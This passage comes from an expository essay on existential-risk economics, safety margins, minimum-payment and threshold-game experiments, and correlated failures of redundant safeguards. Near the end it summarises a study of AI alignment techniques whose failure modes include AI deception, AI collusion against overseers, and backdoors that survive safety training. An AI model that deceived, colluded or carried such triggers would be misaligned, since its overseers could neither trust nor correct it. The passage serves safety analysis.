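Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) calls the long-term goal "existential security", a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. A permanent limit of 1 percent per century would not achieve this, even if people always kept to it.

### What a reduction this century is worth

David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, argues that the value of reducing existential risk now depends heavily on whether risk will fall later. He starts from a simple model of Ord's in which every century of human life has value $v$ and every century carries the same extinction risk $r$. The expected value of the future is

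$$v\left[(1-r) + (1-r)^2 + (1-r)^3 + \dots\right] = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}.$$

At a risk of 20 percent per century, the future is worth $4v$. Halving the risk for this century only, to 10 percent, raises that to $4.5v$. If the risk is 2 percent, the future is worth $49v$, and halving this century's risk raises it to $49.5v$. The gain is $0.5v$ in both cases. Halving the higher risk is more likely to prevent a catastrophe this century, but another catastrophe is also more likely to kill everyone soon afterwards. Eliminating this century's risk would add only $v$, the value of one century of human life.

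Thorstad tests several changes to the model. Cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth in *every* future century would be worth about $0.56v$, and cutting it by nine-tenths $45v$. The gains are larger if each century is more valuable than the last, but a high continuing risk still limits them.

The gains become enormous if humanity is in a "time of perils", a short dangerous period followed by very low risk. The next table gives Thorstad's values for cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent.

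| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.6v$ | $0.4v$ | $0.1v$ |
| 0.1% | $16v$ | $2.8v$ | $0.1v$ |
| 0.01% | $160v$ | $26.9v$ | $0.1v$ |

Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far so soon. Ord and others hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds this too vague. He also thinks that uniting all countries would not increase government concern for safety nearly enough, because the resulting government would have at most about 20 times as many people to protect as a large country has now.

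*The Time of Perils* (2025) is more optimistic about unity. It argues that several leading theories of international relations predict a worldwide system of governance, which could settle disputes and reduce competition between great powers. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* describes less hopeful futures, including one in which AI makes people richer without making them much safer.

Readers of Harris's *Summary* (2023) of Thorstad's paper complained that the paper left out the main reason people expect risk to fall, which is AGI. Thorstad mentions this possibility only in a footnote and says it would take too long to answer. One reader, Wei Dai, thought that an advanced civilisation could build defences against every known danger and would no longer face surprises from new technology. Another, titotal, replied to a similar claim by using Thorstad's arithmetic to show that an AGI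 that permanently halved a 20 percent risk would raise the value of the future only from $4v$ to $9v$.

A small chance that Thorstad is wrong changes his result a great deal. If someone gives a 10 percent chance to two centuries of peril followed by a 0.01 percent risk, and otherwise expects the 20 percent risk to continue, they should value the cut from 20 to 18 percent at about $16v$ on average. A 10 percent chance is not one of the tiny chances of vast gains that Thorstad warns against weighting too heavily.

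His argument also does not show that safety work is a poor investment by ordinary standards. A tenth of a century of all human life is still billions of years of life. Shulman and Thornley's case for spending on safety relies on the lives of people alive today, so it would hold even if risk never fell.

### Wealth, technology and lasting survival

An economic argument for falling risk comes from Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*. In their main model, new technology makes the world more dangerous but also richer, and a planner can give up consumption to reduce the danger. If $A$ is the level of technology and $q$ the share of potential consumption that people actually enjoy, the chance of catastrophe per year is proportional to

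$$A^{\alpha} q^{\beta}, \qquad \beta > \alpha > 0,\quad \beta > 1.$$

Better technology raises the risk if $q$ stays the same. But because $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, people could lower the risk by keeping their consumption constant and putting all further growth into safety.

Whether the planner does enough depends on $\gamma$, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At $\gamma = 1$, every doubling of consumption adds the same benefit. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and the total benefit approaches a ceiling. The results under the best policy are:

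- If $\gamma$ is below 1, the yearly risk settles at a constant level and catastrophe is certain in the end.
- If $\gamma$ is exactly 1, the risk falls in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is time. Catastrophe is still certain, for the same reason as on the middle path in the survival table.
- If $\gamma$ is above 1, the risk eventually falls exponentially, and humanity has a chance of surviving for ever.

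While people are poor, consumption is too valuable for the planner to give up for safety. Once they are rich, more consumption matters little compared with staying alive, so the planner spends heavily on safety. Risk therefore rises and then falls, a pattern called an existential risk Kuznets curve. This happens even if the planner cares little about the distant future.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the model with $\gamma = 1.5$, a central estimate from economics, and a present risk of 0.1 percent a year. With these inputs, the risk peaks in about 25 years and eventually halves about every 170 years, and the chance of lasting survival is about 65 percent. They chose some of the inputs to make the curve clear, so 65 percent is not a forecast.

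Thorstad criticised Aschenbrenner's earlier version of the model, in which consumption caused the danger. He argued that technology is the greater threat, and that even safety technology can be dangerous. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids could also aim one at the Earth. The 2024 model answers part of this criticism by making technology the source of risk. But it still assumes a planner who chooses the best policy for everyone, while real countries have an incentive to let others pay for global safety, as Thorstad also points out.

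In the model, stopping technological progress would eventually make catastrophe certain, because the present risk would continue for ever. Jumping ten years ahead would raise the chance of survival in the example by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity would skip ten dangerous years. In their newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may be high.

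This conclusion applies to technology as a whole. A treaty that stopped only the most dangerous AI research while medicine and safety research continued could still lower the risk, as the 2024 paper acknowledges for selective delays in general. The argument for speed is also weaker if the danger comes from *inventing* new technologies, because reaching a dangerous invention sooner does not make it safer.

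Delay also helps if people use the time to make the invention safer, but nobody has measured how much a month of research reduces the risk. Gan (2026) shows in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* why this matters to a regulator who promises both to keep the monthly risk from AI below a limit and to delay development by no more than a year. In Gan's scenario, the risk from the most advanced AI would be 57 times the limit without further safety research, so researchers have to halve it about 5.8 times. That would take at least 17.2 months, even if a company devoted all its computing power to safety. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so with 12 months of permitted delay the company has at most 30. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises.

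Gan proposes doing the safety research first and then following the original development path, with any spare computing power going to more safety research. Even if research is only just productive enough for this plan, the total risk is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed under the original assumptions. Customers would lose all of the value of AI services over the first two years, and 13 percent of it over five years. These figures rely on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they illustrate the method but do not show how much time is needed.

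### When the loss has no limit

If $L$ is infinite, $L f(x)$ exceeds $c$ wherever the threshold might still be higher, so every margin is too small. If $L is very large but finite, the right margin depends on how quickly high thresholds become unlikely. In the table below, the normally distributed threshold is the same as before, and the fat-tailed one exceeds any level $x$ above 10 with probability $10/x$.

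| Loss from catastrophe | Best protection, normal threshold | Best protection, fat-tailed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 165 | 316 |
| 1 million | 189 | 3,160 |
| 1 trillion | 238 | 3.2 million |

When uncertainty about the threshold's position follows a normal distribution, people can disagree enormously about the value of the future and still want similar safety margins. The same disagreement leads to very different policies if the distribution has a fat tail.

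The economist Martin Weitzman made the best-known argument of this kind in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He called his result the dismal theorem. In a simplified example, there is a 1/2 chance of losing 2, a 1/4 chance of losing 4, a 1/8 chance of losing 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total is infinite even though the worst outcomes are extremely unlikely.

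Weitzman argued that climate change could have this structure. Scientists have limited evidence about extreme warming, so its probability may fall only slowly as the warming gets worse. In his model, the harm from losing consumption also grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society that took the model literally would give up almost everything it has now to secure a little consumption in the worst future.

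William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only in the special case where there is a fat tail and the value of additional consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. He doubted that people value remote disasters in that way. Robert Pindyck similarly argued that the expected loss is finite if the harm has a limit, and that a strong climate policy can be justified without fat tails. Weitzman accepted that some limit was reasonable but pointed out that the answer then depends heavily on where economists set it.

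A limit on the loss seems right for most purposes. Van Dantzig expected the loss from ever larger floods to level off once the nation could no longer exist, and the death of everyone now alive is also a finite loss. But assuming a limit still leaves the size of $L$ open, and with a fat tail the best margin depends heavily on $L$.

### More than one danger

Treating extinction as an infinite loss also doesn't help in choosing between dangers. If extinction from AI and extinction from a pandemic are both infinitely bad, each seems to justify spending the whole budget.

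Suppose humanity has 300 units of protection to divide between two independent dangers. The first has the normal threshold from the earlier example, and the second has the log-uniform threshold. If the first were the only danger, allocating 165 units to it would be best, but that leaves 135 for the second and gives a 37.7 percent chance of surviving both. Allocating 142 to the first and 158 to the second raises this chance to 39.2 percent, although the risk from the first rises from 0.06 percent to 1.8 percent. A margin that is right for one danger on its own can therefore be too large when the same units could reduce the risk from another.

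*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a society may be right not to prevent every catastrophe, even if preventing each one would be worth the cost on its own. Paying for one safeguard leaves people poorer, so paying for the next is a greater sacrifice.

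## What stating a minimum does to effort and cooperation

A planner who has calculated the best level of protection still has to get people to provide it, and the way the planner states the target may affect how hard they try. Critics of minimums expect a stated minimum to drag effort down to it, because people who would have done more will settle for the figure they see. Defenders expect a known threshold to help a group act, because each member can see what the group needs and why their own share matters. (1a3orn's suggestion that Yudkowsky's question might be useful for building coalitions is a version of this hope.)

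Nobody seems to have tested either claim on people who work to prevent existential catastrophe. All the evidence is by analogy, from credit card bills, plans for endangered species and games that students played for money.

### Hiding the minimum on a credit card bill

A credit card bill lists a minimum payment. The customer can pay anything from that amount to the full balance, and usually pays interest on the rest. British and American rules require the minimum to cover at least the month's interest, so that debts do not compound.

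The psychologist Neil Stewart suspected that this protection also lowered payments through anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their judgement towards it, even if the number is arbitrary. *The Cost of Anchoring on Credit Card Minimum Payments* (Stewart, 2009) began with a survey of 248 British cardholders. Of the 196 who owed anything, 113 had paid in full and 83 had paid less, but only 13 of those had paid exactly the minimum. Among the partial payers, people whose minimum was a larger share of their balance also paid a larger share (a correlation of 0.57). But people with different banks may differ in other ways, so the survey could not show that the minimum caused the lower payments.

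Stewart therefore ran an experiment. He gave 413 people a mock bill for £435.76 and asked how much they would pay, given what they could afford. Some saw a minimum payment of £5.42, and the rest saw the same bill without it.

| | Minimum shown | Minimum hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Share who would pay in full | 55.1% | 54.8% |
| Average payment by everyone else | £99 | £175 |

The minimum made no difference to the share of people who would pay in full. Everyone else offered much less when they could see it, including people who were paying many times the £5.42 minimum. If safety targets worked like this, a stated minimum would reduce the protection provided even by those who exceed it. It might still help with those who would otherwise do the least. In a University of Warwick press release, *Research finds customers’ fixation on minimum payments drives up credit card bills* (2008), Stewart said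 that minimum payments protect the small number of people who would otherwise pay nothing.

Researchers working with Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates lenders, found the same pattern in larger studies. In *Increasing credit card payments using choice architecture*, Adams, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues (2018) gave 699 people a hypothetical bill for £977.17. Hiding the minimum raised the average payment from £447 to £535. They also found that first asking people whether they wanted to pay in full raised the share who did so from 34 to 47 percent.

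Guttman-Kenney, Leary and Stewart (2018), in *Weighing anchor on credit card debt*, put similar questions to 3,044 recent customers of a British card company. Hiding the minimum cut the share who chose exactly that amount from 28.5 percent to less than 2 percent, and raised the average payment by about 11 percent of the balance. It also increased the share who paid in full by about 7 percentage points, an effect missing from Stewart's experiment. (The paper says that Stewart found it too, but his own figures show no difference.)

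All of these people were responding to hypothetical bills. Guttman-Kenney, Leary and Stewart compared the answers with the same customers' real payments and found moderate correlations of about 0.4, which they took as reassurance that hiding the minimum might work in practice. The FCA had tried to test this on real payments, but no lender was willing or able to take part.

### The same test with real money

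*Targeting Higher Credit Card Payments* (Guttman-Kenney, 2025) reports that an American lender later ran that test as a randomised trial with 6,714 of its customers. The lender's app stopped showing some of them the minimum when they chose a payment. After six monthly statements, these customers were paying 1.3 percentage points less of their balance than the others. The standard error was 1.2 points, so the true effect probably lies between a fall of 3.7 points and a rise of 1.1. By contrast, one of the hypothetical experiments had found a rise of 12.4 points.

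Hiding the minimum did change some payments. About a quarter fewer customers paid exactly the minimum, but many of them seem to have rounded up to the next dollar. The app also recorded what people entered before they settled on a final amount. With the minimum on the screen, 34 percent first chose less than the minimum, or nothing at all. With it hidden, 53 percent did. The app then warned them that the payment was too small and displayed the minimum, and they generally raised their offer to that amount or slightly more. (Some may have entered a tiny amount just to make the figure appear.)

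Guttman-Kenney concludes that the minimum acts as a target rather than an anchor. An anchor should pull payments towards it from both sides, so many people would pay slightly less than the minimum. People make an effort to reach a target, so payments should gather at it or just above it, as they did in the trial. On this interpretation, the minimum raises the payments of people who would otherwise pay less.

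The trial has limits. Its customers had low credit scores and an average credit limit of about $290. They often had little cash to spare, so many could not have paid much more whatever the app displayed. The minimum was also never completely hidden, because the warning revealed it. But the FCA's hypothetical study of 3,044 customers used the same kind of warning and still found a large effect, so the warning alone does not explain the difference between the two studies.

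A British trial supports the result. Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *The semblance of success in nudging consumers*, studied 40,708 people who had just opened a credit card and were setting up automatic payments. For a random group, the lender removed the option to pay the minimum automatically. The share who signed up for automatic minimum payments dropped from 36.9 to 9.6 percent. After six months, 23 percent fewer people were paying exactly the minimum, but the group's debt was no lower.

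Guttman-Kenney and colleagues identify several reasons. Many people chose a fixed payment barely above the minimum, and some set up no automatic payment and then missed bills. Those who paid more automatically made smaller extra payments by hand. Based on the sign-up figures alone, one would have expected debt to fall by about 4.5 percent. *Do Nudges Reduce Borrowing and Consumer Confusion in the Credit Card Market?* (Adams, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues, 2022) reports two more field experiments, with 183,441 British cardholders, in which other nudges did not reduce long-run debt either.

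*Default Effects of Credit Card Minimum Payments* (Sakaguchi, Stewart and colleagues, 2021) provides the strongest real-money evidence on the other side. It used British transaction records to follow people who switched to automatic minimum payments. They almost stopped missing bills, but their total payments fell by about 40 percent because they no longer made the occasional large payment. This looks more like inattention than anchoring, with people no longer thinking about the debt once the minimum is paid automatically. The study was not a randomised trial, though it compared the switchers with similar cardholders and checked the result with a second method. In the British trial, which was randomised, hiding the automatic minimum did not reduce debt, so a stated minimum may do less harm than the 40 percent fall suggests.

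Raising the minimum payment has sometimes worked better than hiding it. Guttman-Kenney cites research on Quebec, where a rule raising minimum payments to 5 percent of the balance led to a lasting fall in credit card debt but also reduced access to credit. An increase from 5 to 10 percent in Mexico had no such effect on debt.

The evidence from credit cards therefore gives only weak support to the claim that stating a minimum reduces effort. Hiding the minimum changes what people say they would pay but, in these trials, it didn't change how much they actually paid or owed. These results might not carry over to existential risk work, because a government or a rich foundation can usually afford to do more. Guttman-Kenney found no effect even among customers who had room to borrow, but their budgets were far smaller than a government's.

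### Recovery goals for endangered species

Conservation biologists have set minimum standards for protecting species from extinction for decades. A minimum viable population is the smallest population with a chosen chance of surviving for a chosen time. In 1981 the biologist Mark Shaffer tentatively proposed a 99 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years. The Australian state of New South Wales uses a looser standard. According to *A large-scale application of project prioritization to threatened species investment*, the minimum outcome for each species in its programme is a 95 percent chance of a viable population in 100 years.

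The US Endangered Species Act requires the government to write recovery plans for protected species. A plan sets goals, such as a population size, and a species that meets them can come off the protected list. These goals are one place to check whether stating a minimum leads people to aim low.

Tear, Scott and colleagues (1993), in *Status and Prospects for Success of the Endangered Species Act*, reviewed all 314 recovery plans available in August 1991. Of the 54 species with usable population figures, 15 (28 percent) had a population goal at or below their existing population. The first plan for the California condor estimated that 60 birds were left in the wild and set a goal of 50. Of 163 species, 60 (37 percent) had a goal for the number of separate populations that was at or below the existing number.

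Tear and colleagues also compared the goals with a published scale of extinction risk. Of 30 vertebrates, 18 would still count as endangered after meeting their goals, with roughly a 20 percent chance of dying out within 20 years or ten generations, whichever is longer. They wrote that the government was managing many species "for extinction".

About two decades later, *By the Numbers* (Neel, Leidner and colleagues, 2012) examined plans for 1,173 species. For 37 percent of species, the required number of populations was again no higher than the starting number, measured this time when the species was listed. The goals for individual animals and plants were higher than the number alive at listing for 93 percent of species, but Neel and colleagues still considered most of these goals too low for long-term survival, especially in a changing environment.

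It is tempting to conclude that planners asked for the minimum and got too little. There are several objections.

Some low goals have a biological explanation. A species can be in danger because its habitat is disappearing even though many animals remain, and people used this argument to explain the low goals for the spotted owl and the desert tortoise. It does not justify most of the low goals, since 12 of the 15 species were officially endangered and not merely threatened. In other cases, planners may have set a low goal because they thought the remaining habitat was too small to support a safe population.

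Politics is another possible cause. Tear and colleagues suspected that political, social or economic considerations had pushed goals below what biology alone would justify. The law tells agencies to ignore economic costs when they decide whether a species has recovered, but *Biological and Sociopolitical Sources of Uncertainty in Population Viability Analysis* describes frequent challenges to this rule when conservation would hurt influential groups. A logging company would have the same reasons to oppose a high goal if the plan called it a "margin" and not a "minimum". (The incentives of AI companies raise a similar problem.)

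The dates do not fit the framing explanation either. If stating a figure causes low ambition, the problem should have worsened after 1988, when Congress amended the law to require measurable goals. Instead, the share of population goals set at or below existing numbers fell from 13 of 42 before 1988 to 2 of 12 afterwards. These samples are small enough that the fall could be chance, but they do not show an increase.

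The most serious objection is that researchers can't blame the framing without a comparison group of similar species whose planners aimed for something other than a minimum, and they have no such group. A goal based on a minimum viable population also need not be low. American officials considered 10,000 spawning adults enough for a population of shortnose sturgeon. They based this figure on studies of minimum populations in vertebrates, although some other studies gave lower figures. *Recovery of a US Endangered Fish* reports that one population exceeded this goal by at least 500 percent.

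So the recovery plans show that official minimums can be much too low. They do not show that calling them minimums made them so.

### Games with a known threshold

The other claim is that a known threshold helps a group act. Economists and biologists have studied it with games in which everyone loses if the group does too little. Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced an influential version in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008).

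Six students each received €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120 by the end, everyone kept the money they had left; otherwise, they all risked losing it. If every player gave €2 a round, the group would reach the threshold exactly and each player would keep €20.

The threshold was certain throughout, and Milinski and colleagues varied the probability of the loss. Ten groups played at each level.

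| Chance of losing everything after failure | Average left for a player who gives nothing, if the group fails | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10 percent risk, failure made financial sense, because a player who gave nothing could expect to keep €36 instead of €20. At 90 percent, cooperation was worth five times as much as giving nothing and failing, yet half the groups still missed the threshold, most of them narrowly. Knowing exactly how much the group needed was not enough to ensure that groups reached it. Players also had to trust each other to pay and believe that failure was likely to hurt them.

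In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change in a public goods game* (2011), Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues used a similar game to study trust. Groups did better when players could announce how much they intended to give, even though these announcements weren't binding, and worse when some players started out richer than others.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

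Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg made the threshold's position uncertain in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Each group had ten players, who could each contribute up to 20 chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to every player. If the group fell short of the threshold, each player lost €15. Before contributing, the players proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

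When the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, most groups avoided the loss. When they knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, most groups contributed fewer than 100 chips, which made the loss certain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did little to reduce cooperation.

The payoffs explain why. Suppose the threshold is known to be 150, and the group has 149 chips. A player who adds one more pays €1, avoids a €15 loss and receives €0.05. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, the same chip lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15. With the €0.05, she gets back €0.20 for her €1. The next table repeats this calculation for narrower ranges, giving the value of the chip that takes the group to the top of each range.

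| What players know about the threshold | Value of the chip to the player who pays €1 for it | Value to all ten players |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 | €150.50 |
| Between 145 and 155 | €1.55 | €15.50 |
| Between 140 and 160 | €0.80 | €8.00 |
| Between 100 and 200 | €0.20 | €2.00 |

For the group, the chip is always worth more than it costs. A single planner who paid for all the chips and cared about all ten players would buy 200 of them in the last case. This is the rule $Lf(x)=c$ from the dike calculation, which often makes a wider margin worthwhile when the threshold is uncertain. But each player pays the full cost of a chip and gets only a tenth of the benefit. Uncertainty can therefore increase the amount of protection a group *should* buy while reducing the amount its members are willing to buy.

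With these payoffs, paying for the chip is no longer worthwhile for an individual once the range exceeds about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) looked for such a dividing line in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points*. Groups often avoided the loss when the range was narrow but almost never when it was wide. Knowing modestly more could therefore make a large difference near the line but none far from it.

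A further experiment points the same way. In *On the provision of public goods with probabilistic and ambiguous thresholds* (2015), Dannenberg and colleagues found that groups always succeeded when they knew the threshold. Uncertainty generally made contributions more erratic and success less likely, and the harm was worst when players did not even know the probabilities. Early, credible commitments helped. (Dannenberg worked on most of these experiments, so they are not fully independent replications.)

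The collapse depends on the stakes. If each player stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the last chip would be worth €1.55 to her even if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, and giving everything would be in her interest as long as the others did too. Michael McBride (2006) showed in *Discrete public goods under threshold uncertainty* that wider uncertainty can even raise contributions if people value the outcome enough. Each person would lose far more than €15 through extinction. But one company or one small country may change the probability of extinction by much less than one percentage point, which makes free-riding more attractive again.

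### Two kinds of evidence, one pattern

People behave similarly in the credit card trials and the games, although the two seem to support opposite sides. A minimum that people take seriously prompts those who would otherwise fall short to do more, and gives the rest little reason to exceed it. It helps when a cardholder who would have paid nothing pays the minimum instead. But players who know that the threshold is 150 have no reason to contribute a 151st chip, which would cost €1 and return only €0.50 to the whole group.

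Stopping at 150 is harmless in the laboratory because the experimenter has told the players the true threshold. Nobody can do that for existential catastrophe. If an expert body announced that certain measures were the minimum and people believed it, they might cooperate well and still all die because the estimate was too low. If they did not believe it, they would be like the players who knew only a wide range for the threshold. The success of groups with a known threshold is therefore a good argument for research to narrow the uncertainty, but a much weaker one for announcing a minimum while the uncertainty remains.

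The two sets of experiments also have different weaknesses. The credit card trials used real debts and thousands of people, but each person acted alone and faced a fee for paying too little. The games made people rely on one another, but typically had about ten groups in each condition and stakes a student could afford to lose. In the credit card research, a result that appeared repeatedly with imaginary bills disappeared with real ones, which shows how much can change outside an experiment.

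### Publishing a target that includes a margin

One compromise is to publish a single figure that already includes a margin. In the game with a threshold between 100 and 200, an organiser could announce a target of 190. Players would have one number to aim for, and reaching it would leave only a 10 percent chance of the loss.

The number alone probably wouldn't keep a group cooperating. If everyone else is on course to give their share of 190, a player who withholds one €1 chip loses only €0.20. Players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment could already propose a target and make pledges, but their groups still failed to cooperate when the threshold was uncertain. The researchers thought this might explain why countries agree on a climate goal and then act as if they could not see the danger.

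A target works better if missing it has a consequence. Suppose the organiser returns all contributions, and cancels the payments that go with them, unless the total reaches 190. In a group that reaches 190 with equal shares, each player spends €10, receives €9.50 and faces an average loss of €1.50, for an overall cost of €2. If one player withholds a chip, everyone gets their money back and then certainly loses €15. Withholding a chip now costs that player €13 because the rule creates a certain, artificial threshold at 190, although nobody has learned anything new about the natural one.

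Treaties do something similar when they take effect only after enough countries have ratified them. Players may doubt that anyone would enforce a refund, because a group with 189 chips would be foolish to give up the protection it already has. Penalties for individual members avoid this problem. The treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a limit on training runs that includes some margin, and it penalizes countries that break the limit.

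A safety target could also state two figures, an aim and a floor. *Estimating Limit Reference Points for Western Pacific Leatherback Turtles* sets a main population threshold at the level where the turtles reproduce most productively, and a much lower safeguard threshold, at 10 percent of the original population, to make very bad outcomes unlikely even when uncertainty is large. The danger is that people may treat the floor as the aim. The American credit card trial offers a small hint that an extra figure can backfire. When the app included an option to pay half the balance, more people chose that amount, and for the first few months fewer people paid in full.

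An experiment could test these ideas by repeating Barrett and Dannenberg's game with a threshold between 100 and 200 and giving groups different announcements.

| What the organiser announces | What it would help to test |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the range | How much groups contribute without a stated figure |
| "The best estimate of the minimum is 150" | Whether a minimum raises contributions or pulls them down |
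| "Aim for 190" | Whether a higher figure leads to higher contributions |
| "Aim for 190, which is 150 plus a margin of 40" | Whether people ignore a margin once they can see it |
| "Aim for 190, or all contributions go back" | Whether a margin needs enforcement |

At the original prices, contributions might collapse under every announcement except the refund, and the experiment would then be a poor test of anchoring. The organiser should therefore also run sessions in which the expensive chips cost €0.15 instead of €1. A player would then gain from buying a chip worth €0.20 to them, provided that the others gave enough to bring the total into the range. Any remaining differences would be more likely to come from the announcements.

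The experiment would need many more groups than the earlier ones. With ten groups in each condition, a difference as large as eight successes against three would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time if the announcements made no difference. Thirty groups for each of the five announcements would require 1,500 players, or 3,000 with both sets of prices.

Students playing for €15 would still be a poor substitute for officials and grantmakers. A foundation could run a more realistic test by asking its staff to divide a real budget among projects to reduce existential risk. Half of the staff, chosen at random, would first read an estimate of the minimum needed for each project, and the rest would read the same evidence without that figure. The foundation would have to spend the money as the staff decided, because the credit card studies found a large gap between what people said they would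 pay and what they paid.

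## When extra layers and margins fail to add safety

A group that agrees to aim above the minimum still has to turn its extra effort into extra safety. Redundant safeguards do this efficiently if they fail independently, as the dog owner's two plans did, but they add much less safety if one cause can defeat several of them.

### How a shared cause limits redundancy

Analysts of nuclear plants have allowed for common-cause failures since the early 1970s, according to the textbook chapter *Common-Cause Failures*. Their simplest tool is the beta-factor model. A fraction $\beta$ of each safeguard's failures comes from a shared cause, and the rest are its own. In the version described in PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a software company's manual, the shared cause always disables every safeguard in the group. If each of $n$ safeguards fails with probability $q$, the chance that all of them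 fail is approximately

$$\beta q + \left[(1-\beta)q\right]^n.$$

Suppose two layers each fail 1 percent of the time, and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause. The shared cause makes both layers fail 0.1 percent of the time. Each layer also fails for its own reasons 0.9 percent of the time, and these separate failures coincide 0.0081 percent of the time. In total, both layers fail together about 0.108 percent of the time, nearly 11 times the 0.01 percent expected if they were independent.

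| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.100% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.100% |

A third layer hardly helps, because no number of similar layers can bring the risk below 0.1 percent. Separating the two existing layers helps much more, since halving the shared fraction would reduce the two-layer risk to 0.059 percent.

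Extra lifeboats cost more per life saved when a shared cause can make every set fail at once. If each set works nine times in ten and failures are independent, a second set costs about $1 million per life saved and a third about $10 million. If half the failures instead come from a shared cause, such as a ship leaning too steeply for the crew to launch any boat, the second set costs about $1.9 million per life saved and the third about $38 million.

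The model is crude because a real shared cause may disable only some of the safeguards. Nuclear analysts have more detailed models for such cases, and decades of failure records from which to estimate the shared fraction. Nobody has comparable records for safeguards against existential catastrophe, so any value of $\beta$ for them is largely a guess. Planners who leave $\beta$ out and multiply the failure rates together are also guessing, because they are assuming that $\beta$ is zero.

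### Whether AI alignment techniques fail together

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine this problem for techniques meant to keep AI systems from causing harm. They imagine ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1, where disaster happens only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is one in ten, so nine of the techniques add nothing. The beta-factor model covers the cases in between. If just a tenth of each technique's failures are shared by all ten, the chance of disaster is about 1 percent.

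To see how much real techniques overlap, Dung and Mai compared seven of them against seven failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing:

- Safety tax: developers can't or won't accept the cost or loss of performance that the technique requires.
- Capability jumps: AI becomes extremely capable or improves very suddenly.
- Deception: AI systems learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals.
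- Collusion: AI systems work together against the people overseeing them.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
- Hard judging: checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Bad generalisation: good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Vulnerable to |
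|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Training rewards answers that people rate highly | All except safety tax and collusion |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) | Another AI rates the answers, using written principles | All except safety tax |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger AI | All except safety tax |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | All except deception (safety tax unclear) |
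| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | Deception, bad generalisation |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains stronger ones on the results | Safety tax, bad generalisation |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | Safety tax (capability jumps and collusion unclear) |

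RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same weaknesses, and RLHF differs only on collusion. These three are among the easiest techniques to adopt because they fit the way companies already train AI. A company that used all three would get much less protection than it would from three techniques with different weaknesses.

Debate and representation engineering share only one clear weakness, bad generalisation. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on combining them, though nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice. They also suggest public funding for Scientist AI, since private companies are unlikely to accept its safety tax.

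More generally, they advise researchers to favour techniques whose failures are uncorrelated with those of existing ones, often even if the new techniques are less reliable. For the two layers with a 0.108 percent chance of joint failure, adding a third layer of the same kind that fails 1 percent of the time reduces the risk by 0.008 percentage points. Adding an unrelated layer that fails 10 percent of the time reduces it by 0.097 points, about twelve times as much.

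Dung and Mai compared the techniques in theory, without measuring failure rates, and they call their analysis exploratory. Their table and text disagree in places. For example, they mark iterated amplification as unaffected by deception and collusion in the table, but write in the text that both could affect it. Two techniques can share a failure mode without failing on the same occasions, and techniques that look unrelated may share a weakness that isn't on Dung and Mai's list. They also left out monitoring and safety evaluations, which might fail for different reasons from training.

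They do cite one experiment in which several techniques failed together. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF, fine-tuning on good examples and adversarial training could all leave a "backdoor" in a language model, so that it still misbehaved when a prompt contained a particular trigger.

### More guards at nuclear sites

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that a redundant layer can do harm, whereas in the beta-factor model it is at worst useless. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, experts told Congress that American nuclear sites needed more guards. Sagan warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure, because extra safeguards can create common-cause failures, let people shirk and encourage riskier operation.

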